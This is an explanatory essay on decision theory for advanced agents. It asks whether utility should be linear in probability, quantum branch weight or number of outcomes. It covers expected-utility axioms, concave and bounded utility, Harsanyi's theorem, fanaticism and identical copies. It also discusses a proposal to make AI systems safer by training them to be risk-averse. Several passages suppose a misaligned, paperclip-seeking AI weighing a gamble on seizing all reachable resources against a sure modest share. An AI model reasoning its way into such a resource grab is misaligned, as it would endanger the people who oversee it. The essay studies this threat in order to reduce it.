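# Should an advanced agent's utility be linear in probability, quantum measure or number of outcomes?

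## What a utility function can be linear in

In economics and much of philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what the results will be. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s.

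Expected utility theory puts very few limits on what an agent can want. An agent may consider two flourishing planets exactly twice as good as one, or it may think the second adds hardly anything. This difference rarely affects everyday choices, but it matters a great deal for an agent powerful enough to choose between a modest share of the reachable universe and a gamble on the whole of it.

An advanced agent's utility might be proportional to the probability of an outcome, to the amount of good in it, or to its quantum measure, which is the weight that physics assigns to each branch of a many-worlds universe. Proportionality to probability is part of expected utility theory, but proportionality to amount is a separate claim about what is valuable, and an agent can reject it without being irrational. Quantum measure is harder to classify because it can be treated as a kind of probability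 or a kind of amount, and an agent would choose different gambles depending on which it used.

### Lotteries, and why utility is linear in probability

A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option with a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. A roulette bet is a lottery, and so is an operation with a known success rate. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

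EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Why multiply and add, instead of (say) looking only at the worst case? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered indirectly. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries and worked out what those preferences must be like for some utility function u to reproduce them by this formula. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, presents the conditions as five axioms, which come to this in words:

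- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this the most questionable axiom, since it is hard to see why reason should demand a verdict on gambles nobody will ever face.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. A clever trader could lead someone who breaks this rule round a circle of swaps, collecting a fee on each lap.
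- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good as B. Many people feel that no odds could justify risking death for £10. The same people will cross a road to pick up a £10 note.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then "A with probability a, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability a, otherwise C", whatever C may be.
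- Reduction: only the final probabilities count, however many coin tosses and draws produce them.

Independence is what makes preference linear in probability. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* is short enough to follow without symbols, or nearly. Take the best outcome on offer and the worst. For every lottery L there is a number U(L), between 0 and 1, such that the agent is indifferent between L and a plain ticket that pays the best outcome with probability U(L) and the worst outcome otherwise. Now toss a biased coin that yields L with probability a and some other lottery M with probability 1 − a. By independence, replacing L and M with their equivalent tickets leaves the value of the whole unchanged. What remains after the replacement is one big ticket, which pays the best outcome with probability aU(L) + (1 − a)U(M). Hence

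U(aL + (1 − a)M) = aU(L) + (1 − a)U(M).

If L is as good as an 80% ticket and M as good as a 20% ticket, a fair coin between them is as good as a 50% ticket. One more percentage point of probability is always worth the same, whether it lifts the chance of the best outcome from 0 to 1% or from 99% to certainty. Someone who would pay extra for that last point breaks independence. (Some philosophers defend such people, with theories that weight probabilities unequally.)

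None of this determines the utilities themselves. The theorem gives a function u for each agent whose preferences fit the axioms, unique except for its zero and its unit, but different agents can have very different functions. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of two agents with utilities u and √u, who rank all sure outcomes identically but disagree about lotteries. Stefánsson likewise says that the theory assumes neutrality towards risk in utility, but not in money or other goods. If two people are offered even odds of winning or losing £5,000, one may accept and the other decline while both maximise expected utility. In 1948, the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage drew a single utility curve for someone who both insures a house and gambles.

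### Four shapes and one gamble

Let x be the amount of something the agent cares about. A utility function over x is *linear* if it rises in proportion to x:

u(x) = x

It is *concave* if each further unit adds less than the one before, as with

u(x) = √x

It is *bounded* if it stays below some ceiling however large x becomes. A common example, with α setting how fast the curve approaches its ceiling of 1, is

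u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

And it is *satiable* if beyond some level c more adds nothing:

u(x) = min(x, c)

These properties overlap only partly. The last two functions are also concave, and the bounded one is satiable for practical purposes, since the gains eventually become negligible. The forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal for making AI systems safer, treats "resource-satiable preferences" and utility functions concave in resources as the same idea. This is slightly imprecise, because √x is concave everywhere but increases without bound.

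MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* defines an agent as risk-averse if it always likes getting a lottery's average payoff for certain at least as much as the lottery itself. This holds exactly when the agent's utility function u is concave. A linear u makes the agent indifferent between the two (risk-neutral), and a convex u, one that bends upwards, makes it prefer the lottery. The *certainty equivalent* measures this attitude. It is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery, which is the amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility.

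Now suppose an agent can have 1% of all the resources it could ever reach, for certain. Or it can gamble, with probability p of getting all of them and otherwise nothing. Measure resources as a share, so that the sure option is s = 0.01 and everything is 1, and set u(0) = 0. The agent accepts the gamble when p × u(1) is greater than u(s), that is, when

p > u(s) / u(1)

The ratio on the right is the utility of the sure 1% on a scale where getting everything has utility 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures utility in the same way. Stefánsson's example is a person who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. If a 75% chance of an apple (otherwise citrus) is as good to her as a banana for sure, then the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from that of citrus to that of an apple. The sure 1% in the gamble on the universe corresponds to the banana.

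| Utility of a share x | Accepts when p exceeds | Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.01% | 71% |
| x (linear) | 1% | 50% |
| √x (concave) | 10% | 25% |
| 1 − e^(−100x) (bounded) | 63% | 0.7% |
| min(x, 0.01) (satiated at 1%) | never | 0.5% |

The linear agent takes the gamble if the chance of winning is better than one in a hundred. The square-root agent needs better than one in ten, because it values having everything only ten times as much as having 1%. The agent satiated at 1% can't gain by gambling, and is indifferent only when p is 1.

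The threshold in the bounded row depends heavily on α. It is 9.5% with α = 10, close to the square-root agent's, and 1.6% with α = 1, close to the linear agent's. So we can't predict much from the fact that an agent's utility is bounded unless we also know how close the sure option brings it to the bound. (In a sense all five agents have bounded utility here, since nobody can own more than 100%.) A bound makes a real difference when the prize has no size limit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that would choose $500 for sure over a 50% chance of any sum, however large. An agent with unbounded utility could not have this preference, because for any sure payment and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that it would take the gamble.

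How risk-averse an agent looks also depends on the stakes, because any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Forethought describes an agent with α = 0.000001 per dollar, which is almost exactly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and even odds of $2,001 or nothing. This agent looks risk-neutral on small gambles, but its utility formula implies that it would accept about $693,000 for sure instead of even odds of nothing or any fortune, however large.

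Logarithmic utility, which is common in economics, is a special case. The log of zero is minus infinity, so a logarithmic agent refuses the gamble at every p below 1, even though it would always like more. It refuses only because losing would leave it with exactly nothing, and a utility of minus infinity violates continuity. If losing leaves it with a millionth of everything instead, it accepts the gamble when p is above two thirds.

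### Resources and final value

The example gamble is over resources, and few agents would want resources for their own sake. They want what resources can produce. Let g(r) be the amount of the finally valued thing that an agent can make with resources r, and v its utility for that thing. Then its utility for resources is

u(r) = v(g(r))

and a bend in u can come from v or from g.

Forethought's standard example is a misaligned AI that wants paperclips. For simplicity, it assumes that each extra unit of resources yields the same number of extra paperclips, so the AI's utility curve has the same shape over resources as over paperclips. If that assumption fails, the two curves have different shapes. Suppose an AI values paperclips linearly but mines the richest ore first, so that its output grows only as the square root of its resources. It will require a 10% chance of winning to accept the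 example gamble, even though it is risk-neutral in paperclips. Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, argues that this pattern should be common, since agents do the best things first and the best things run out. Large economies of scale can have the opposite effect. If output grows as the square of resources, an agent whose final utility is the square root of its output is linear in resources and accepts the gamble at a 1% chance.

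We therefore can't infer an agent's final values from its gambles with money or compute. A philosophical argument about whether happiness (for example) has diminishing value also doesn't settle how an agent persuaded by it would bet with resources, unless we know how resources turn into happiness. Forethought's safety proposal is to train AIs towards the 1 − e^(−αw) curve over their wealth w. The proposal is deliberately about resources, whatever the final values turn out to be.

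### What "risk-averse" means

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the philosopher William MacAskill's use of "risk-averse" for an AI with diminishing returns from resources. Harms understood the term to mean an agent that is intrinsically averse to risk and accepts less in exchange for a sure thing. Such aversion is usually considered a bias, and it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Diminishing returns are ordinary and don't require an intrinsic aversion to risk.

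MacAskill's co-author on the Forethought work replied that being risk-averse with respect to a quantity X means preferring the less spread-out of two lotteries with the same expected X. An agent can have this preference because its marginal utility diminishes or because it distorts the probabilities, and only the distortion breaks the axioms. Economists almost always use the term to mean diminishing marginal utility. Harms conceded the point about usage.

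That seems right as a matter of usage, and the phrase "with respect to X" matters. An agent can be averse to risk in one quantity and neutral in another, and we can't say whether such an agent is risk-averse without naming the quantity. In the same exchange, the co-author mentions agents that are risk-averse about consumption at a given time and risk-neutral about length of life. Another example is an agent whose utility is a concave function of the sum of its payments over all time. It avoids gambles with its total income but doesn't care whether the money comes early or late.

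But a long-running philosophical complaint lies behind Harms's first reaction, so it wasn't merely a slip about words. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that they value money linearly, so that the step from £0 to £50 is worth exactly as much to them as the step from £50 to £100. One eagerly takes an even bet of £100 and the other turns it down, and the only explanation they offer is that one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Expected utility theory can't accept both people's accounts of themselves, because it implies that anyone who declines the bet has a concave utility for money. Many economists reply that utility only represents choices, so it doesn't matter if a single curve combines two psychological attitudes. Philosophers tend to want utility to explain a choice or justify a recommendation, which it can't do if it only summarizes the choice. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*,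 Stefánsson and Bradley report the charge that the orthodox view conflates two attitudes. They also object to the usual repair, a separate risk function, because it makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from what people desire.

An agent's choice in the example gamble doesn't reveal which of the two attitudes it has. An agent that is linear in resources but squares the probability of winning, treating a 10% chance like a 1% chance, switches at exactly the same threshold as the square-root agent. It is clearest to use "risk-averse in X" only for a utility curve that bends down over X, and to call the distortion of probabilities "risk weighting".

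### Branches and their weights

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in the 1950s, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Afterwards the branches have practically no effect on one another. Each branch has an amplitude, a complex number, and the square of its magnitude is the branch's weight. The weights add up to 1. If a mirror lets a tenth of the light through, a single photon sent at it passes through in branches with a total weight of 10% and bounces off in branches with a total weight of 90%. Physicists predict how often each result will turn up using the Born rule, which treats the weights as probabilities. It is disputed whether an agent that believes in all the branches has reason to treat them that way too.

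Suppose branch i has weight wᵢ and contains an amount nᵢ of whatever the agent cares about. There are at least four ways to value the whole:

- branch by branch, as the weighted sum of the utilities: V = Σ wᵢ u(nᵢ)
- by the weighted total, with a single utility function U applied at the end: V = U(Σ wᵢ nᵢ)
- by the survivors' average, the weighted sum over only those branches in which the agent survives, divided by the weight of those branches: V = Σₛ wᵢ u(nᵢ) / Σₛ wᵢ
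- by a plain count, in which every branch counts once, however small its weight: V = Σ u(nᵢ)

Suppose a quantum device decides the example gamble. The agent then owns everything in branches with total weight p and nothing in the rest, and we consider no other branches.

An agent that values the world branch by branch makes the same calculation as before, with branch weights in place of probabilities, so every threshold in the table still applies.

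With the weighted total, the sure option comes to 1% and the gamble comes to p. Any U that keeps rising prefers the larger total, so the agent accepts as soon as p exceeds 1%, and it makes no difference how sharply U bends. The square-root agent that held out for 10% has become a gambler at 1%. (If U levels off at a total of 1%, the agent is indifferent above that point.)

The curvature of U matters again if the gamble depends on something that is the same in every branch, such as an unknown string of digits of π. The agent then wins in all branches or in none, so there is nothing to average across. It compares p × U(1) with U(0.01), where p is its ordinary degree of belief that it will win. Under a square-root U, the threshold is back at 10%. Quantum risks are called *physical risks*, and risks like the π gamble are called *logical risks*. An agent that values each branch separately treats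 the two alike.

Yass draws a closely related contrast for separate universes. An AI with convex utility might cooperate with its counterparts in other universes, each expecting the others to reason as it does. If it cares only about resources in its own universe, it prefers the all-or-nothing chance it already has, so it has no reason to share. But if its utility is convex over the summed measure of its counterparts' resources across all universes, it can gain from trade.

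If the agent loses and lives on with nothing, the survivors' average still includes the losing branches and gives the same result as evaluating branch by branch. If losing kills the agent, those branches drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, p cancels, and the average is u(1). An agent with linear or square-root utility that maximizes this average then accepts the bet at any p above zero.

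The plain count also ignores p. Suppose the device splits the world into k branches whichever option the agent takes, and the gamble wins in m of them. The agent accepts when m/k exceeds u(s)/u(1). If there is one winning branch of weight 0.1% and one losing branch of weight 99.9%, m/k is one half, and the linear and square-root agents both accept. If we describe the losing side more finely, as 999 branches instead of one, m/k falls to 1/1000 and both agents decline.

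## The case for valuing outcomes in proportion to their number

There are strong arguments, some of them from the theory of risk itself, that a hundred flourishing planets are a hundred times as good as one. This value judgement leads the linear agent to take the example gamble at any chance of winning above 1%, which many people find reckless.

Philosophers call the general view totalism. As Wilkinson (2020) describes it in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, and this sum has no upper limit. A good life adds the same amount whether it is the only one or the trillionth, because the trillionth person enjoys life as much as the first.

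### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add, though, instead of averaging, or adding and then flattening the result? The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the addition from premises about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate those premises in terms of what is good for people:

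- What is good for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is good overall obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex-ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means that it applies before anyone knows how the risks will turn out.)

The proof needs only two people and a coin. Let V(a, b) be the moral utility of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, and set V(0, 0) = 0. One coin toss gives both of them their prizes on heads and neither on tails. Another gives Ann her prize on heads and Bob his on tails. Ann has a 50% chance of a either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of b either way, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. Moral utility is linear in probability, so

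½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When a choice affects only Ann, the Pareto principle makes the moral ranking follow hers, which means that V(a, 0) is a fixed multiple of a. The same goes for Bob. Moral value is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and if it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility goes on the same scale.

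The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities added up in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's rankings of gambles, and nothing in the premises makes them proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units each then have a total utility of 4.5, against 3.2 for one person with ten and another with none. Adding these utilities favours the worse off, which is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. To get a linear scale, Harsanyi needs the further premise that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it has more expected well-being. An even chance of doubling their well-being or losing it all would then be no worse for a person than keeping what they have, which the philosopher John Broome thought implausible at first sight.

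One reply is that "twice as much well-being" has no meaning until we give it one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. Broome suggests that we can define amounts of well-being by people's rankings of gambles, and Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi along similar lines. The economist John Weymark, who had formalized Sen's objection, conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He still rejected their proposal on normative grounds.

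This dispute affects how we value the quality of each life more than how we value the number of lives. Taking the square root of each person's well-being makes the second unit of happiness within a life count for less than the first, without making the second happy person count for less than the first.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so by itself it can't compare one planet's worth of people with a hundred. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, close that gap with weaker premises about risk. They show that the value of a prospect must be the expected value of

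Σ [φ(uᵢ) − φ(c)]

where uᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i, φ is any continuous increasing function, and c is the level at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. With n people at the same level u, the sum comes to n[φ(u) − φ(c)], which is proportional to n however much φ bends. If resources turn into lives at a constant rate, an agent with these values accepts the example gamble at 1%.

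An agent with diminishing returns from numbers can choose an option that gives everyone affected a lower chance of flourishing. Suppose Ann and Bob will each either flourish (1) or not (0), and the agent values the square root of the total. Under the first option, both flourish with probability 50% and otherwise neither does. Under the second, only Ann flourishes with probability 40%, only Bob with probability 40%, and neither with probability 20%. The agent scores the first at 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and the second at 0.8, so it picks the second. But Ann and Bob would both choose the first, which gives each of them a 50% chance of flourishing instead of 40%.

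Some people will think the agent chose well, because it made it likelier that someone would be left to flourish. The argument assumes that this has no value beyond its value to Ann and to Bob. That follows from Harsanyi's view that moral evaluation should depend on individuals alone, and not on the separate interests of a state or a culture. A person who thinks the survival of humanity matters over and above the people in it will reject the Pareto principle in such cases, and is free to do so. Egalitarians also reject it, but they have the opposite preference. Gustafsson and colleagues discuss their view that it is better for Ann and Bob to win or lose together, since neither then ends up better off than the other. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that wants paperclips, because the Pareto principle concerns individuals' prospects and paperclips have none.

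### Lives that nobody can affect

Under the additive view, an agent can also ignore what it can't change. Marcus Fleming, who in 1952 proved a related theorem that doesn't involve probability, pointed out that we can then disregard our ignorance about Martians and about people in the far future. Most other views require us to consider such things. For example, if we value the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection.

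The proof by Gustafsson and colleagues includes an argument that such dependence is a mistake. Suppose there are two ways, A and B, of arranging life for the people here, and a distant civilization that exists if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who holds that A is better if the civilization exists and B is better if it doesn't must prefer the plan "A on heads, B on tails" to "B on heads, A on tails". But the preferred plan is no better for anyone, because everyone here has an even chance of each arrangement under both plans, and neither plan affects the distant people.

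This argument also applies to an agent with diminishing returns from the total. The square-root agent in the example gamble requires a 10% chance of winning. Suppose it learns of a civilization it can never reach, containing as much value as everything it could ever own. If it counts those lives in its total, it now accepts the gamble at a 1.2% chance. A large world pushes such agents towards linear choices in general, which is a separate argument for linearity. The agent could avoid the shift by counting only the lives it can affect, but then it has to explain why those lives have diminishing value together while the others don't count.

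### Whether identical copies count separately

Exact copies of minds are the hard case for any view that values outcomes by their number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication.

His ethical argument starts with the choice of whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe such a copy would exist, because random processes would produce every possible human brain state. Unification then implies that nobody can ever cause any experience. It also makes a person's consciousness depend on what exists in distant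 galaxies. A brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

The other main argument is that evidence depends on how many observers have each experience. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible experience, a few observers get a reading of 3.1 by chance. The 2.7 reading is evidence because far more observers get it. If identical experiences merge into one, each possible experience occurs only once, and the 2.7 reading no longer has that majority.

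These are good arguments that two experiences exist, but the case for linear value also requires that the second be worth as much as the first. This seems obvious for pain but less so for pleasure. Someone can agree that a hundred identical happy simulations contain a hundred experiences and still think that the last ninety-nine add little value. The infinite universe counts against Unification, but it is also a problem for a linear agent, because adding one more life can't raise a total that is already infinite.

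Duplication also doesn't guarantee a whole number of experiences. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, with every wire and component split lengthwise by an insulating sheet. Each half can then compute independently, so there are two minds instead of one. If the sheet covers only part of the circuitry, only part of the stream of experience is duplicated. He also argues that if the insulation is unreliable and lets signals through some of the time, there can be, in a sense, a fractional number of identical experiences. Linear value can accommodate fractions, but the agent then needs a theory of how much experience a physical system contains, and can't rely on counting minds.

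### Double or nothing

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. After Bankman-Fried agreed that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted on the assumption that the two Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Fortune,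 2024).

Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and the chance that anything survives by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Worlds, if so | Expected worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

The linear agent values playing 100 rounds at 7.2 worlds, though all of that value comes from an outcome that will almost certainly not happen. The square-root agent refuses the first round because it needs at least a 71% chance of doubling to stake everything.

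Another problem is that the linear agent has no best plan if the game has no limit on rounds. It ranks a plan to stop after 101 rounds above a plan to stop after 100, and the same holds at every later point. But if it never stops, it loses everything with probability 1.

In the example gamble, the reachable resources limit the number of doublings. An agent that starts with the sure 1% can double it six times, to 64%, and has a 1.8% chance of getting that far. The linear agent accepts all six gambles if it keeps winning, but stops at 64% because another win could at most bring it to 100%, and a 51% chance of 100% is worth less to it than a sure 64%.

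### Why the Kelly rule doesn't settle it

The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, is a well-known alternative among gamblers to betting everything on every round. It sets the fraction of one's wealth to stake so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins with probability q, the fraction is 2q − 1. In Cowen's game, it would be 2% if one could stake part of a world.

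A Kelly bettor practically never goes broke. After 100 rounds of Cowen's game, it is ahead of the all-in bettor unless the all-in bettor has won every round, which has a probability of 6 in 10³⁰. With more rounds, the chance that the Kelly bettor is ahead gets closer to 1.

But the Kelly bettor's expected wealth after those 100 rounds is only 1.04 worlds, against 7.2 for the linear agent. The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so it is the right rule for an agent with logarithmic utility. Its long-run guarantee is about how often the Kelly bettor comes out ahead. A linear agent also cares by how much, and its rare wins are so large that they outweigh all the other cases. It has already taken into account that it will almost certainly end up with nothing, so telling it this doesn't point out a mistake in its reasoning. Its values may still seem absurd, but the Kelly rule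 isn't a separate reason to think so.

In practice, a linear agent is cautious when its possible winnings are capped or when each extra unit of resources gains it less, as with the AI that mines the richest ore first.

### Tiny chances of vast prizes

Cowen's objection referred to the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli made famous in 1738. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The first toss contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected payoff, the second ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on. The sum is infinite, so a linear agent would give up any finite amount to play, even though it has a 50% chance of receiving only 2 units. Bernoulli proposed that utility is logarithmic in wealth. This makes the expected utility of the game finite, but it is still infinite for games whose payoffs grow fast enough.

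Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* uses a promise instead of a coin. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to deliver, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. A linear agent can consistently refuse if its probability that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. But it needs a reason to assign probabilities this way, and for some kinds of reward there may not be one.

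Exotic physics is a less far-fetched source of such prizes. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considers an AI that values copies of some genome, up to a limit of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of the whole. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. If n is vastly larger, neither option matters much. Such an AI may assign a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to strange physics that would let it make 10²⁰⁰ copies, in which case it stakes everything on that possibility.

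Salamon notes that the ability to do physics experiments doesn't rise in proportion to how much of the universe one owns. Suppose that with 1% of the reachable resources, the AI has 90% of the chance of finding exotic physics that it would have with all of them. It then wants better than a 90% chance of winning before it accepts the example gamble, so it looks far more cautious than the square-root agent. An agent whose utility is linear in copies, with no upper bound, might therefore be among the easiest to satisfy with a modest, certain share of ordinary resources.

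### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson poses the problem as a moral choice in a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

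He calls the general principle Fanaticism: for any probability above zero, however small, and any modest value, some finite prize is so large that a tiny chance of it, at that probability, is better than getting the modest value for certain. Every agent that maximizes expected utility and has no upper limit on its utility accepts this, including the square-root agent.

Wilkinson thinks we should accept Fanaticism, and his arguments don't assume expected value theory. The first argument proceeds by small steps. Saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. Saving vastly more, with the probability multiplied by 0.999999 again, seems better still. About 46 million such steps bring the probability below 10⁻²⁰, and if each step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To reject this conclusion, one has to say that at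 some point no prize, however large, can make up for reducing the probability by one part in a million.

Wilkinson admits that some will find this easy to accept. It may be easier to accept than it looks, because the argument works only if the same proportional reduction in probability is acceptable every time. Someone could hold that a large enough prize always compensates for *some* reduction, but that the acceptable reductions keep shrinking. The probability might then never fall below one half.

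A second argument is that multiplying every payoff by the same number should not reverse a preference. Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies Fanaticism must either allow such reversals or let rankings depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability. An agent with bounded utility does reverse its preferences in this way, like Forethought's agent that looks risk-neutral only while the stakes are small. But these reversals follow from diminishing returns, so the argument will persuade mainly those who already doubt that moral value has them.

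The Egyptology objection is stronger. If an agent avoids Fanaticism by capping total value, whether it should take a long shot depends on how close the world's total already is to the cap, and that total includes the value of lives in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson considers this perhaps the most compelling of the arguments at first sight and defends it against objections by Russell and Goodsell.

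Most people's first objection to Fanaticism is that it is too counterintuitive. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a fair warning, but it is a weaker reply than he suggests, because the experiment shows that people often ignore small probabilities without thinking, and many still reject Dyson's Wager after thinking hard about the numbers.

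Nicholas Smith argues that real agents can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so they must be free to treat any probability below some small threshold as zero. Wilkinson replies that agents would need the same tolerance when applying the threshold. If they may ignore probabilities below the threshold, they may also ignore probabilities up to twice the threshold, then three times, and so on until they may ignore all probabilities.

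Bradley Monton objects that we only live once. Maximizing expected value gives good results over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that the moral value of the world depends on countless decisions by different agents, so even fanatical choices eventually give good results if enough agents make them. This reply works for separate donations whose successes add up, but not for Cowen's game, where every round puts the whole world at stake and one loss wipes out all previous gains.

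Denying Fanaticism in full generality is very hard, according to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Suppose there is some improvement that, when made to every possible outcome, always outweighs moving a thousandth of the probability from a good outcome to a bad one, however good the first and bad the second. An agent certain of an excellent outcome would then gain by moving a thousandth of the probability to a terrible outcome in exchange for that improvement. After a thousand such trades, the excellent outcome has no probability left, and if it was far enough above the terrible one, every outcome still possible is worse than the one the agent gave up. Bounded utility avoids this contradiction because it doesn't satisfy the assumption. For an agent whose utility is close to its upper bound, even a vast improvement is worth less than avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance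 of falling to the bottom.

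## The case for diminishing, bounded or satiable value

Most people who refuse the linear agent's gambles rely on an intuition, rather than a theory, that additional value matters less once a great deal of it is safe. This is clearly true of food and money, since a person benefits less from each additional amount. It is harder to show for flourishing worlds, because each one is as good for its inhabitants as any other.

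### A hundred identical worlds

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, the cryptographer Wei Dai describes a choice where what's at stake is copies of a simulated world rather than money or food. A reliable being tells everyone on Earth that they live in a simulation and that 100 copies of it are running in different places. All the copies run the same deterministic program on the same data, so they have never diverged and never will, and none affects any other. The organization that maintains them is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or it can stake its remaining funds on a bet with a 1% chance of paying for all 100. If it loses the bet, every copy stops.

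With p set at exactly 1%, the example gamble saves 0.01 × 100 = 1 copy on average. The alternative saves one copy for certain, so a linear agent is indifferent. The inhabitants' prospects don't favor either plan, because any particular copy has a 1% chance of surviving under both. Yet Dai would choose the sure copy, and guesses that most people would too. A square-root agent also strongly prefers the sure copy, since it values that copy at 1 and the bet at 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

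Dai uses the term "identical copy immortality" for the underlying intuition that further copies add little value, and that losing some of them matters little provided that one survives. The same intuition may explain why few people would be pleased by an AI that filled the universe with copies of a single blissful mind. It is compatible with Bostrom's view that two identical brains have two experiences, since the second experience can be worth less than the first.

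One reader of Dai's essay thought ordinary risk aversion explained the preference, since a sure X is nicer than a 1% chance of 100X. Another replied that we are cautious with money because the first $100 is worth more to us than the last, but that we still need a reason to value the first simulation more than the last.

A better rival explanation is that people want *something* to survive. To test this, we can make the 100 worlds all different. Many people would probably still keep one for certain, though they would regret losing the other 99 much more. If so, part of the preference in Dai's case is a desire to avoid extinction, which has nothing to do with copies. A third reader's variation, in which someone else is safely running another 50 copies, also supports this explanation. Indifference then seems much more reasonable. The square-root agent still prefers to keep one copy for certain,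 but the difference in utility shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.02.

Dai presents the case as an unsolved problem. If one surviving copy is nearly as good as 100, then copies of us in other quantum branches or possible worlds should make our deaths here unimportant, but hardly anyone believes they do.

### How much variety can explain

A second copy of a good book adds less to a library than a different book of equal quality. The same may be true of minds. Suppose there are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all equally happy, and eight of the ten must die. Choosing at random would kill Alice 80% of the time. A linear agent would consider this as good as any other way of choosing, but most of us would spare Alice and one Bob.

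Variety seems to matter within a life too. Alex Mennen, writing on the forum LessWrong, compares living n more ordinary years with living next year and then repeating it n times, with memory wiped after each repetition. Some year of a life must be at least as good as the average year, so if the value of a life were the sum of its moments, repeating that year would be at least as good as living normally. Mennen expects nearly everyone to prefer the normal life, even if next year will be an unusually good one.

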